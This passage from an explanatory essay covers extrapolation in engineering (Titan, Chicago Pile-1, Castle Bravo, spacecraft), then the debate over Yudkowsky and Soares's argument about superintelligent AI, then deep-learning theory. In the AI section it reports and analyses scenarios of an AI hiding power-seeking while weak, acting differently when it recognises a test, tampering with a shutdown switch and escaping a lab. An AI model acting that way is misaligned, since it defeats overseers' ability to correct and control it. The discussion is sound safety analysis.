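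This was *Titan*'s second hull, built after the first cracked in 2019. *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), a report by the NTSB, the American transport safety investigator, says that OceanGate tested two one-third-scale models while developing the replacement. One imploded at a pressure equivalent to 2,800 metres of water, and engineers stopped the other test at 2,500 metres because the model was about to fail. They blamed wrinkles in the carbon fibre and switched to building the cylinder from five layers glued together, but they never tested a model made this way. A computer analysis that assumed a perfectly made cylinder had predicted that it would survive to about 7,500 metres.

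The finished hull survived a pressure test equivalent to 4,200 metres. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), OceanGate then made 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before taking passengers to the wreck. *Titan* reached it 13 times in 2021 and 2022. On its last dive it imploded at about 3,350 metres, well within the depths it had already survived. OceanGate had not tested how many dives the hull could take. It also had not studied the effects of a winter outdoors in freezing weather or of being towed across about 2,900 miles of open ocean.

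OceanGate relied on sensors to warn when the hull was wearing out. Eight microphones monitored the hull for the sound of breaking fibres, and the system counted each sound that was loud enough as a "hit". One of the company's engineering directors said that 30 hits in a dive produced a yellow warning and 50 produced a red one, which required the pilot to abort. Sixteen strain gauges measured how much the hull deformed.

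On 15 July 2022, people inside *Titan* and on a nearby boat heard a loud bang as the submersible surfaced from its 80th dive, counting those made with the first hull. Some strain readings jumped. Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive, looked at the data and told his director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." *Titan* made three more deep dives that month, and the microphones never recorded enough hits to set off a warning.

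The strain gauges had recorded a clearer sign of damage. OceanGate plotted strain against time, which made dives hard to compare. The NTSB plotted it against depth, because depth determines the pressure on the hull. An undamaged hull gives a straight line on this plot, and the lines were straight up to the 80th dive. After that, some lines curved in the top 500 metres. The NTSB concludes that layers of the hull had probably separated. Near the surface the separated layers could respond differently, but at greater depth they behaved much as they had before.

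The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, published in June 2026, found that strain at one gauge increased 21 per cent faster with depth over the first 300 metres of a dive in August 2021 than over the whole dive. On the dive of 19 July 2022, four days after the bang, the difference was 98 per cent. Over the full depth, strain increased at almost the same rate on both dives.

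The investigators disagree about some of what followed. The NTSB thinks something else must have damaged the hull later, because the hull survived two more dives to full depth. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada thinks damage probably built up with each dive, but does not claim to know whether the bang caused the change in the readings. The data from the last dive did not survive. But the U.S. Coast Guard found that OceanGate should have analysed the 2022 data and acted on them, and the NTSB says the hull should have gone out of service after the 80th dive.

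### What 50 hits meant

A count of 50 hits means danger only if hulls of the same kind are known to produce about that many before they fail. To find out, OceanGate would have had to load several such hulls until they broke and record the sounds. Instead it set its thresholds using the first hull and the scale models, which it had made differently. It had some reason to trust the monitoring, since sensor data had let engineers stop the second model test in time. But nobody had checked whether a hull of glued layers would fail more quietly.

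Silence from the microphones was also ambiguous. Three of the eight recorded no hits on any dive in 2022, and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that OceanGate could not tell during a dive whether a microphone had stopped working. No one had shown that a warning would come early enough for the submersible to reach the surface, which took hours.

NASA had made a similar mistake with O-ring erosion. On the coldest flight before *Challenger*, gas had eroded an O-ring by a third of its radius, and managers called this a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission, objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. Nobody could explain why it had stopped at a third.

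### Ways to limit extrapolation

Strictly, a safety factor is the load at which something fails divided by the greatest load it is meant to carry. For submersibles, engineers use depth in place of load. OceanGate originally wanted a factor of 2.25 at 6,000 metres, which required a hull that could survive at 13,500 metres. The pressure test of the final hull showed only that it could survive at 4,200 metres, or 1.09 times the depth of the Titanic wreck.

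A safety factor can give some protection against effects the designer does not know about. A factor of three would have limited the load on the strut to 33 tonnes. The strut of double length, which buckles at 75 tonnes, would then have been safe, but one of triple length buckles at 33 tonnes, which leaves no margin. At Tacoma, a safety factor on the strength of the steel would have helped little, because extra strength does not add damping.

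In a proof test, engineers apply more than the normal load before anyone relies on the structure. The test can reveal bad workmanship, but it does not show how much more the structure could carry or how many times it could carry the same load. It also covers only the kind of load applied. Before the Passerelle Solferino opened, its engineers had 150 people dance on it to a beat chosen to expose vibrations, but it still swayed when the public arrived.

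Small steps help if engineers measure the right thing at each one. Suspension bridges became more slender over decades, and their movements in the wind were a warning that Moisseiff did not heed. Aircraft wings can start to vibrate as the deck at Tacoma did, so test crews raise the speed a little at a time, shake the wings, and measure how quickly the vibration dies away. This amounts to measuring c − aU in the Tacoma equation while it is still positive, and the crews stop if it is falling towards zero.

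Testing to destruction is expensive, but it shows both how much load a design can take and how it fails. When the Dee Bridge collapsed, Stephenson was already working on the Britannia Bridge in Wales, where trains would run through wrought-iron tubes spanning 460 feet, much farther than any earlier girder. William Fairbairn loaded small tubes until they broke. The top usually buckled before the bottom tore, which engineers accustomed to cast iron did not expect. He then built a 75-foot model, about one-sixth of full size, and repeatedly broke it and strengthened the part that had failed. In the last test it carried more than twice as much as in the first. As Galileo's argument predicts, the stress from the tube's own weight would be about six times as great at full size, and the designers had to allow for that. The bridge opened in 1850 and carried trains until a fire in 1970.

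## Projects that must succeed at the first attempt

William Fairbairn could break his model tube, strengthen it and break it again, but some projects don't allow this. A project is first-attempt-critical if nobody can repair a failure at its first full-scale use or try again. A telescope too far from Earth for astronauts to reach is one example, and some people think an AI far more intelligent than humans would be another.

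Trial and error works only if somebody survives each failure, notices it and can try again. An airliner crash may kill everyone on board, but other aircraft of the same type keep flying, and investigators can study the wreckage so that engineers can change the design. If the first failure ends the project, nobody can use the lesson in a second attempt.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that each use of a device fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n uses without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is so high that this chance is below 5 per cent, a clean record would be surprising, so we can rule out such values with 95 per cent confidence. The boundary is at

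(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The space shuttle completed 24 flights before the one that destroyed *Challenger*. That record was compatible with a failure rate as high as about one in eight. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, all under the conditions of use. A project that happens only once has no earlier trials, so confidence has to come from tests of parts or smaller versions, together with a theory that connects those tests to the real thing.

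### Chicago Pile-1

On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi and his colleagues started the first nuclear reactor in a squash court under the stands of a disused football stadium in Chicago. Nobody told the mayor, according to UChicago News. They had planned to build the reactor outside the city, but construction there fell behind.

A uranium nucleus that splits releases two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Each fission causes k further fissions on average. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows. Fermi's reactor was a pile of graphite blocks with lumps of uranium inside. The graphite slowed the neutrons down.

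Fermi's group first built about thirty piles that were too small to sustain a reaction. Neutrons leak out through the sides of a small pile, so their density falls with distance from a source at the bottom. *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (2008) describes how Fermi compared this fall with the one that leakage alone would cause. If the density fell more slowly than that, the multiplication factor k would be above 1 in a pile big enough for leakage not to matter. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) reports that the first such pile of 1942 had a k of 0.87, partly because of iron cans and impure uranium oxide. Better materials raised it to 0.918 and then, by that summer, to above 1.

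The small piles could not show exactly when the big one would start, so the physicists measured it as it grew. A few uranium nuclei split spontaneously. In a pile with k below 1, each neutron they release leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

neutrons, if we count one per fission for simplicity. That is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. One divided by the neutron count therefore falls towards zero as k approaches 1. Fermi plotted a version of this quantity, corrected for the size of the pile, and extended the curve to zero. It reached zero at the 56th layer. Until then, strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept the reaction down. The crew took them out once a day to measure, and Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official report of 1945, notes that any one strip was enough to stop the reaction.

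The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) describes the final day. At 10:37 in the morning George Weil pulled the last control rod partway out. The count rose, and Fermi pointed to where it would level off on the graph, which it did. They repeated this several times, with a prediction at each step. At 11:35 a safety rod dropped in because someone had set its trigger too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. In mid-afternoon the count kept rising without levelling off. Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes at about half a watt, then shut it down. One man had stood by with an axe to cut the rope that held up an emergency rod, and three others had been ready to flood the pile with cadmium solution.

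Fermi also had time to react, because some neutrons come out late. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chicago Pile-1* (2016), k reached 1.0006. At that value the reaction takes about 1,155 generations of neutrons to double. Most neutrons in a graphite pile cause the next fission within about a thousandth of a second, which would make the doubling time 1.2 seconds. But about 0.65 per cent of them come from the decay of fission fragments, on average some 13 seconds later. The average generation therefore lasts

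0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13 ≈ 0.086 seconds

and the doubling time is about 100 seconds, long enough for someone to push in a rod. This protection disappears if k goes above roughly 1.0065, because the prompt neutrons can then sustain the reaction by themselves. Physicists had discovered delayed neutrons in 1939, so Fermi knew about this limit and stayed well below it.

Fermi made the reactor's start-up less risky by dividing it into small steps that he could reverse. He could do this because he knew from theory what to measure and which value was dangerous. He still needed the tests, because he could not have worked out from theory how pure his graphite was.

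German physicists put more trust in untested theory. Reed found that none of their wartime piles had a control mechanism, because Werner Heisenberg believed that a pile would stabilize itself at about 800°C. Reed thinks Heisenberg's reasoning was wrong. None of the German piles sustained a reaction, so the Germans never tested this belief.

The American method had gaps too. The first production reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, was designed for 500 million times the power of Fermi's pile. Soon after it started in September 1944, the reaction faded. Fission was producing xenon, which absorbs neutrons, and earlier piles had run at too low a power to make the problem obvious. The engineers had left room for extra fuel, and adding it overcame the effect of the xenon. They were also lucky that the effect they had missed slowed the reaction rather than speeding it up.

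### Setting fire to the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might get hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. No small-scale test could settle this, and if the reaction had spread, nobody would have survived to learn from the mistake. Hans Bethe soon calculated that such a reaction was extremely unlikely.

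Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave a fuller calculation in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. A fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses it, so they compared the energy fusion would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. Nobody had measured the fusion rates well, so they assumed very high ones, and the losses were still larger at every temperature. They only had to show that the air could not burn, not predict what it would do. Even so, they wanted more work on the problem, because the argument was complicated and the experimental evidence was thin.

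A calculation like this can also be wrong. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that the risk has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the risk of disaster is one in a billion if a project's safety argument is sound, but one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and one in a hundred projects with a flawed argument ends in disaster. The total risk is then about one in 100,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the argument is flawed. A more precise calculation would not reduce that risk, but a separate check by other people might.

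The project's leaders also had to decide which bomb to test. One design fired one piece of uranium into another. They were confident it would work and had very little uranium to spare, so they used it on Hiroshima without a full test. They were much less sure of the other design, which used explosives to squeeze plutonium, so they tested it in New Mexico in July 1945. Beforehand, the scientists bet on the size of the explosion, and their guesses ranged from zero to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT, compared with an actual size of about 21,000 tons.

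### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected an explosion equivalent to about 6 million tons of TNT, but got 15 million. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers had assumed that the more common form would contribute almost nothing, but it reacted too.

Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat outside the official danger zone. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September.

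Some of the world's leading weapons designers made this mistake, using a theory that had worked well for them. Checking their arithmetic would not have revealed it. They needed an experiment on lithium under the right conditions, or someone who thought to question the assumption. The calculation about the atmosphere could have had the same kind of flaw, because it would have left out any source of energy that nobody had thought of.

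### Spacecraft

Astronauts repaired the Hubble telescope in orbit, but the James Webb Space Telescope works about 1.5 million kilometres away, where no crew can reach it. It had to unfold itself after launch. NASA counted 344 single-point failures, meaning items that could each ruin the mission by failing alone. If each had worked with a probability of 99.9 per cent, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them worked would have been

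0.999³⁴⁴ ≈ 0.71

The James Webb Space Telescope had 344 items whose individual failure could have ended the mission. For a 95 per cent chance of success, each could fail no more than about once in 6,700 attempts. Proving that by testing alone would take some 20,000 trials of each item. The engineers relied instead on well-understood physics and on tests of large parts. They unfolded the sunshield on the ground and found tears and loose fasteners. They also cooled the mirrors and instruments in a huge vacuum chamber for about three months. The telescope unfolded successfully in January 2022.

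NASA lost two Mars missions in 1999, although nobody doubted the theory of how spacecraft move. Software for the Mars Climate Orbiter reported the push from its thrusters in pound-force seconds, but the navigators' software treated the figures as newton-seconds, so the navigators underestimated the push by a factor of 4.45. The orbiter came within about 57 kilometres of the surface instead of the planned 226, too deep in the atmosphere to survive. Ten weeks later the Mars Polar Lander disappeared. Its software probably registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as a landing and switched off the engines in mid-air. Engineers had run a test that could have caught this, but the leg sensors were wired wrongly, and they did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring.

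Each of NASA's 1999 Mars missions had to succeed at the first attempt, but NASA could continue the Mars programme after a failure. In 2008 it landed the Phoenix spacecraft, which was similar in design to the lander it lost in 1999.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, think that humanity itself would get only one attempt with superintelligent AI, meaning AI that is better than every human at almost every mental task. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about the difficulty of aligning such an AI, or giving it the goals its developers intend. The central argument runs roughly like this:

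1. A superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, so there would be no second attempt.
2. Developers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to do this, and conditions will be different once an AI is strong enough.
3. The field is closer to alchemy than to a mature science, so nobody can predict which methods will survive the change.
4. If anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, it will therefore end in disaster.

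They conclude that governments should stop the research by treaty. In a review also called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler stresses that they do not think alignment is impossible. They believe people would solve it with enough retries, as happened with flight.

The argument also assumes that training tends to produce the wrong goals, since a first attempt can succeed if the default result is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which favoured people who had children but produced people who love ice cream. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) replies that evolution could adjust only genes, whereas training adjusts every parameter of the network directly. The paper argues that upbringing is a better comparison, because people raised to believe that charging interest is wrong usually believe it. This is a good reason to expect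 training to be more precise than evolution, but it doesn't show that training is precise enough. People also sometimes reject what their parents taught them once they leave home.

### Whether a failure would be final

Barnett and two colleagues deny a sharp line between AIs too weak to resist control and AIs strong enough to take over. They give Microsoft as an example of something in between, since nobody could easily shut it down but it could not conquer the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar stage, in which people can see problems and correct them. All three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, so they have a commercial interest in being right.

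In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) doubts that a superintelligent AI would be sure to defeat humanity. Other AIs could watch it for signs of trouble, and laboratories could make it harder to steal the files it runs on or to make a dangerous virus. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to keep the other AIs on humanity's side either.

These replies make it more likely that the first failures will be recoverable, but they do not show that later ones will be. If AIs keep improving, one may eventually be able to defeat everyone who opposes it. Paul Christiano, who used to lead research on aligning language models at OpenAI, agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He wrote this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a 2022 post that predates the book.

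People could get another try by detecting a bad AI early and switching it off. Adler replies that this scheme would then have to work the first time. That is true, but people could rehearse it many times on weaker AIs, as Fermi's team rehearsed with their rods. Fermi's graphite pile had no way to stop Weil from pushing the rod back in, so the comparison fails if the AI can interfere with the switch.

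### Whether tests on weaker AIs are any use

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky blurs the claim that the first critical try has to succeed with the claim that people cannot learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano accepted the first claim but rejected the second. He expected ordinary research to teach people a great deal, and was more worried that companies would go ahead without solving the problem, because nothing would force them to solve it first.

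Collier argues in *More Was Possible* (2025) that the "one shot" claim makes sense only if AI leaps suddenly from below human ability to far above it. Continuous progress, even if fairly fast, would give people more than one chance. She reports that Yudkowsky denies his argument depends on a leap. Kraus also finds no clear reason in the book to expect a clean break between AIs that are safe to study and AIs that are too powerful to stop.

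Collier is right that gradual progress makes the extrapolation shorter, because each AI differs less from the one before. But gradual progress does not remove the threshold. Fermi could raise k as slowly as he liked, and the reaction would still start to grow once k passed 1. He was safe because he could tell from measurements below the threshold how far away it was. Researchers would need similar measurements for AI, and they might not get them, because an AI that wanted power but was waiting until it could win would behave, while it was weak, just like one that meant well. Watching a weak AI therefore wouldn't help them tell which kind they had. Even a billion friendly conversations would bound the failure rate only for conversations in which the AI had no chance of winning.

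Barnett and colleagues object that this reasoning would also justify suspecting people who are merely being kind. A colleague who brings cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should take that idea seriously without specific evidence. They are right that suspicion needs evidence. But we trust colleagues partly because long experience has taught us what people are like, and we have much less experience of AIs. Training also rewards AIs for seeming friendly, which makes their friendliness weaker evidence of good intentions. The book's online supplement, in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, adds that an AI that recognises a test might hide behaviour it would show elsewhere. It also concedes that when AIs have tried to kill their operators in laboratory scenarios, it is unclear how far they were only playing a role.

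Barnett and colleagues' best evidence is the history of OpenAI's language models from GPT-1 to GPT-5. The models became far easier to control because the company released them, noticed problems and fixed them. This shows that trial and error works on AIs whose failures people can survive. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, were also survivable, but they happened despite all the earlier fixes.

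### Whether the field is like alchemy

The supplement compares present alignment plans to the many plans alchemists had in the year 1100 for turning lead into gold, none of which was going to work. It also cites OceanGate, whose staff had measurements that could have revealed the danger in *Titan*'s hull but lacked a theory to interpret them. Adler makes a similar comparison with reactors, noting that nuclear physicists know the value of k at which a reaction grows out of control, whereas nobody knows at what point an AI becomes extremely dangerous.

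Collier objects that real alchemists wrote detailed laboratory notes rather than grand theories. She has a point about their style, but the notes did not help them make gold.

Another of the supplement's examples weakens its argument. It says that doctors who believed in the four humours could not have cured rabies, while modern doctors can prevent it if they treat a patient soon after the bite. But when Louis Pasteur gave his rabies vaccine to a boy bitten by a dog in 1885, he could not see the virus or grow it in a dish, and nobody could properly explain immunity. He had weakened the virus by drying the spinal cords of infected rabbits, and had tried the method on dogs. So a field can succeed at something difficult long before it is mature. However, Pasteur relied on trial and error on animals, and Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers won't have that option when it matters.

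Fermi's pile is a harder case for Yudkowsky and Soares. It worked at the first attempt only four years after the discovery of fission, so a young field can pass such a test. But Fermi had an equation for the danger and a way to measure the numbers in it. On that comparison, Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the present state of alignment, since neither they nor their critics can point to an equivalent of k, the neutron multiplication factor.

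### Which disagreements are factual

Researchers can investigate some of these disagreements now by measuring how much each generation of AI improves on the last, and by checking whether methods that control one generation still work on the next without new fixes and whether AIs behave differently when they recognise a test. If the methods kept working across many generations, including in tests the AIs could not recognise, Yudkowsky and Soares's second premise would look much weaker. If the methods failed with each new generation, Barnett and colleagues would have to explain why the last failure would be harmless.

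Whether a superintelligent AI could defeat humanity is also a question of fact. Nobody can safely test it as a whole, but people can test or predict parts of it. Adler mentions the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who is sceptical about AI catastrophe. Lee expects an AI to escape from a laboratory at some point, spread across the internet and do serious damage, but he doubts that it could kill everyone.

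The disagreement about what to do in the meantime is only partly about facts. Adler is not certain that the book is right, but he thinks even a 1 or 2 per cent chance of human extinction is far too high if anything can be done about it. Someone could accept that estimate and still disagree about how much progress to give up. The two sides also disagree about who has to prove their case. Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky and Soares's theory unfalsifiable and want evidence from existing AIs before they take it seriously, while Yudkowsky and Soares want proof of safety before anyone builds the machine. Nobody could directly test the fear about the atmosphere either, but the physicists could break it down into rates of heating and cooling and put a limit on each. Nobody has yet done that for superintelligent AI, either to show that it would be safe or that it would not.

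## What is explained in deep learning and what is not

Nobody fully knows why training succeeds, why trained networks do well on new data, what computation a given network performs, or how a system will behave in new conditions. Someone who says that nobody understands deep learning may mean any of these. By 2026 researchers had partial theories of training and of performance on new data, and good empirical rules for how performance improves with size. They could trace some of the computations inside a large network, but not most of them. They had very little theory of how systems behave in new conditions.

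### Why training succeeds

Gradient descent can get stuck in a poor local minimum, but in large networks it seldom seems to. Theorists can partly explain this by studying an idealized network with infinitely many units in each layer. With the usual starting values, each parameter barely moves during training, but the small changes add up to a large change in the output. The output then depends almost linearly on the parameters, which makes the squared error convex, so theorists can prove that gradient descent works. Simon and colleagues point out that the internal representations of such a network also barely change, whereas real networks learn new ones.

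Theorists know more about the size of the steps. Suppose the loss near the bottom of a valley is kw²/2, where w is a parameter and k measures how sharply the valley curves. Each step multiplies w by 1 − ηk, where η is the learning rate. If η is below 2/k, w shrinks towards zero, and if η is above 2/k, w swings more and more widely. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when each step uses the whole training set, a network's sharpest curvature tends to rise to about 2/η, or 200 for a learning rate of 0.01, and stay there. Theorists can explain that it stops rising because the swings push the parameters towards flatter ground, but they cannot yet explain why it rises in realistic networks.

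### Batch normalization

Practitioners kept using batch normalization, a method that speeds up training, after researchers cast doubt on the reason for it. A computer usually trains a network on small batches of examples. For each number that passes between two layers, batch normalization takes its values across the batch and rescales them:

x̂ = (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the values in the batch, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For example, the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then computes γx̂ + β. It learns γ and β during training, so it can undo the rescaling if that lowers the loss.

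Ioffe and Szegedy reported in *Batch Normalization* (2015) that their method let a leading image classifier reach the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. They thought it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", their name for the change in a layer's inputs as earlier layers learn. Having to keep adjusting to new inputs should slow a layer's learning, so holding the mean and variance of those inputs steady should help. Bjorck and colleagues objected in *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) that nobody had defined the shift precisely, which made the explanation hard to refute.

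Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the 2015 explanation on networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. They normalized the inputs to each layer, then added random noise whose mean and variance changed at every step, which made the inputs less stable than in a network without normalization. If the 2015 explanation were right, the benefit of normalization should have disappeared. But the noisy networks trained almost as well as networks normalized without noise, and much better than plain ones. The same amount of noise stopped a plain network from training at all.

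They also tried a broader definition of the shift. They calculated how a layer's parameters should change, updated the earlier layers, and calculated again. If batch normalization reduces the shift, the two results should be closer together with it than without it. The results were about as far apart with it, or further, although the normalized networks learned better.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization makes the loss smoother. Early in training, the gradient changed nearly a hundred times less along each step in the normalized network than in the unnormalized one. In terms of the valley, k is smaller, so larger steps are safe. Their experiments are strong evidence against the original explanation, at least for networks like theirs, but the evidence for the new one is weaker. The smoothing accompanied faster training, but that doesn't show it was the whole cause.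 Their proof also covers only a single added layer.

No explanation has won general acceptance since. Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, writes that the mechanism "remains largely unexplained" and offers a proof that, if a network's inputs vary widely, many normalization layers together limit how sharply it can respond to them. Other researchers start from the fact that doubling a layer's weights doubles both x − μ and σ, so the output stays the same. The size of the weights, ‖w‖, then matters only because it changes the effective learning rate, which *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) gives as η/‖w‖². The steps therefore shrink automatically as the weights grow.

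These accounts could all be partly right. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) says the 2015 and 2018 explanations are complementary but smoothing is easier to test. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still gives internal covariate shift as the problem.

Most language models now use related methods that rescale the numbers within each example instead of across a batch. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen et al., 2025) replaced these methods with the function tanh(αx), which squashes extreme values but calculates no means or variances. In a language model with 70 billion parameters, the training loss was 1.45 either way. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that a similar S-shaped function did better than normalization. So the rescaling itself may not be necessary, at least in these networks.

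The wrong explanation did little harm, because anyone who used batch normalization could see how quickly the loss fell.

### Why trained networks do well on new data

A network with more parameters than training examples can memorise the examples. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2017 by assigning random labels to the photographs in a standard training set. Ordinary networks learned the labels perfectly, though no pattern connected them to the photographs. A bound on error based only on what a network can fit therefore can't explain why the same network, trained on the true labels, does well on new photographs.

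The usual answer is that gradient descent favours simple solutions among the many that fit. The easiest case to solve is a network with two layers and no nonlinear step. Suppose that a pattern in the data has strength a and that the network's current estimate of it, s, is the product of two equal parameters. With very small steps, training gives

ds/dt = 2s(a − s)

If s starts at 0.001, the network learns half of a pattern of strength 4 by time 1.0, and half of a pattern of strength 1 by time 3.5. A one-layer model, for which ds/dt = a − s, learns half of each by time 0.7. Weak patterns are more likely to be noise, so learning the strong ones first may help the network on new data. Simon and colleagues report that ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler functions first. But except in special cases, nobody has found a precise definition of "simple" under which networks find the simplest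 solution that fits the data.

### Scaling laws

Researchers can predict how well a larger network will do much better than they can explain it. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 14 per cent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form of a scaling law as

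L = L∞ + A/N^α

where N is the number of parameters (or the amount of data or computation), L∞ is a floor, and A and α come from fitting the curve to measurements.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), fitted a version with no floor on the loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives their exponents as about 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. The fit can't hold indefinitely, because it implies that a big enough model would predict text perfectly.

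Developers used these laws to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations (*Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, 2024). Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D as C^0.27. By this result, a developer with 100 times the computation should use about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as much data.

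In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and disagreed. They fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and also estimated the best allocation in two other ways. Their three estimates of the exponent for N were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. In practice this came to about 20 tokens per parameter. For a budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations,

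6 × N × 20N = 5.76 × 10²³

which gives N ≈ 69 billion and D ≈ 1.4 trillion. DeepMind had spent about that much on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's team trained a new model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on most tests.

The correction also contained an error. With the published numbers, the formula gives an optimal size of only about 32 billion parameters for that budget. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues traced the inconsistency to a faulty fit. Their own fit, with α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, gives about 70 billion.

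Two other papers from 2024 examined why Kaplan and Hoffmann had differed. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song found that Kaplan's team had left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, which are a large share of a small model but a tiny share of a large one. They got an exponent close to Kaplan's from Hoffmann's formula when they counted parameters as Kaplan had and used models as small as his. Tomer Porian and colleagues also attributed the difference to training settings that did not suit small models. Developers had extended the distorted results from small models to large ones, whereas the factor neglected at the Dee Bridge mattered mainly in large girders.

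A scaling law predicts average loss, which is a poor guide to particular abilities. Besiroglu's fit predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, yet Gopher scored 60 per cent on a test of exam questions in 57 subjects and Chinchilla nearly 68. A large change in something rare can also have little effect on the average. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from guessing among ten digits to always being right. The loss on those tokens falls from 2.3 to 0, but the overall loss falls by only 0.00023.

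Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that this is often an effect of the scoring method. For example, if a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, raising per-token accuracy from 80 to 95 per cent raises the success rate from 11 to 60 per cent. Scaling laws are even less informative about behaviour, such as whether a model refuses dangerous requests, because it depends heavily on further training.

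### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues think that theories like these will grow into a science, which they call learning mechanics. They offer five lines of evidence:

1. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, such as the two-layer one above.
2. Networks often become easier to analyse when theorists imagine them as infinitely wide or deep.
3. Simple empirical laws describe some overall quantities, such as loss and curvature.
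4. Theorists can separate the effects of some training settings. The best learning rate usually changes with a network's width, but the right scaling keeps it nearly constant, so engineers can find it on a small, cheap model.
5. Different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

The work on training settings is the best evidence that theory can help engineers train a larger model. But Simon and colleagues admit that the theory concerns infinite width and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at real sizes, and that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". They regard predicting the exponent of a scaling law before someone measures it as a decisive test, and no theory can yet do this reliably.

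One argument, based on the steam engine and the aeroplane, is that a theory can explain more than the machine that prompted it. Thermodynamics explains much more than engines, and aerodynamics helped to explain how birds fly. These examples show that theory can follow practice, but not that it will do so soon. Anaesthetists, for example, still lack a full explanation of how general anaesthetics work.

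Simon and colleagues respond to sceptics who say that decades of work should have produced a theory by now. They reply that successful networks are recent, that experiments on them are cheap, and that major sciences also took decades. Others object that solvable networks are far too primitive to explain a language model. Simon and colleagues answer that a theory of one part can be useful before anyone has a theory of the whole, and the work on learning rates supports this. Even if AI soon works out the theory itself, they want one that people can follow, because people will need to oversee AI.

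Cheng argues that practice "may permanently outpace" theory for systems like these. Cheng's reason is that language, logic and mathematical formulas are discrete, while a network's parameters vary continuously and all affect one another, so any description loses information. But the equation for the two-layer network describes two such parameters exactly. A description can also be useful even if it loses information. The temperature of a gas leaves out almost everything about its molecules, but engineers find it very useful.

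Cheng has a better point about history. Shannon was studying how to predict the next letter in 1948, but for over seventy years no theory predicted that training a machine to do this would produce reasoning. Cheng and Simon's group could also both be right, because theorists might learn to predict a network's loss and its best learning rate without being able to explain how it answers a particular question.

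### What a network computes

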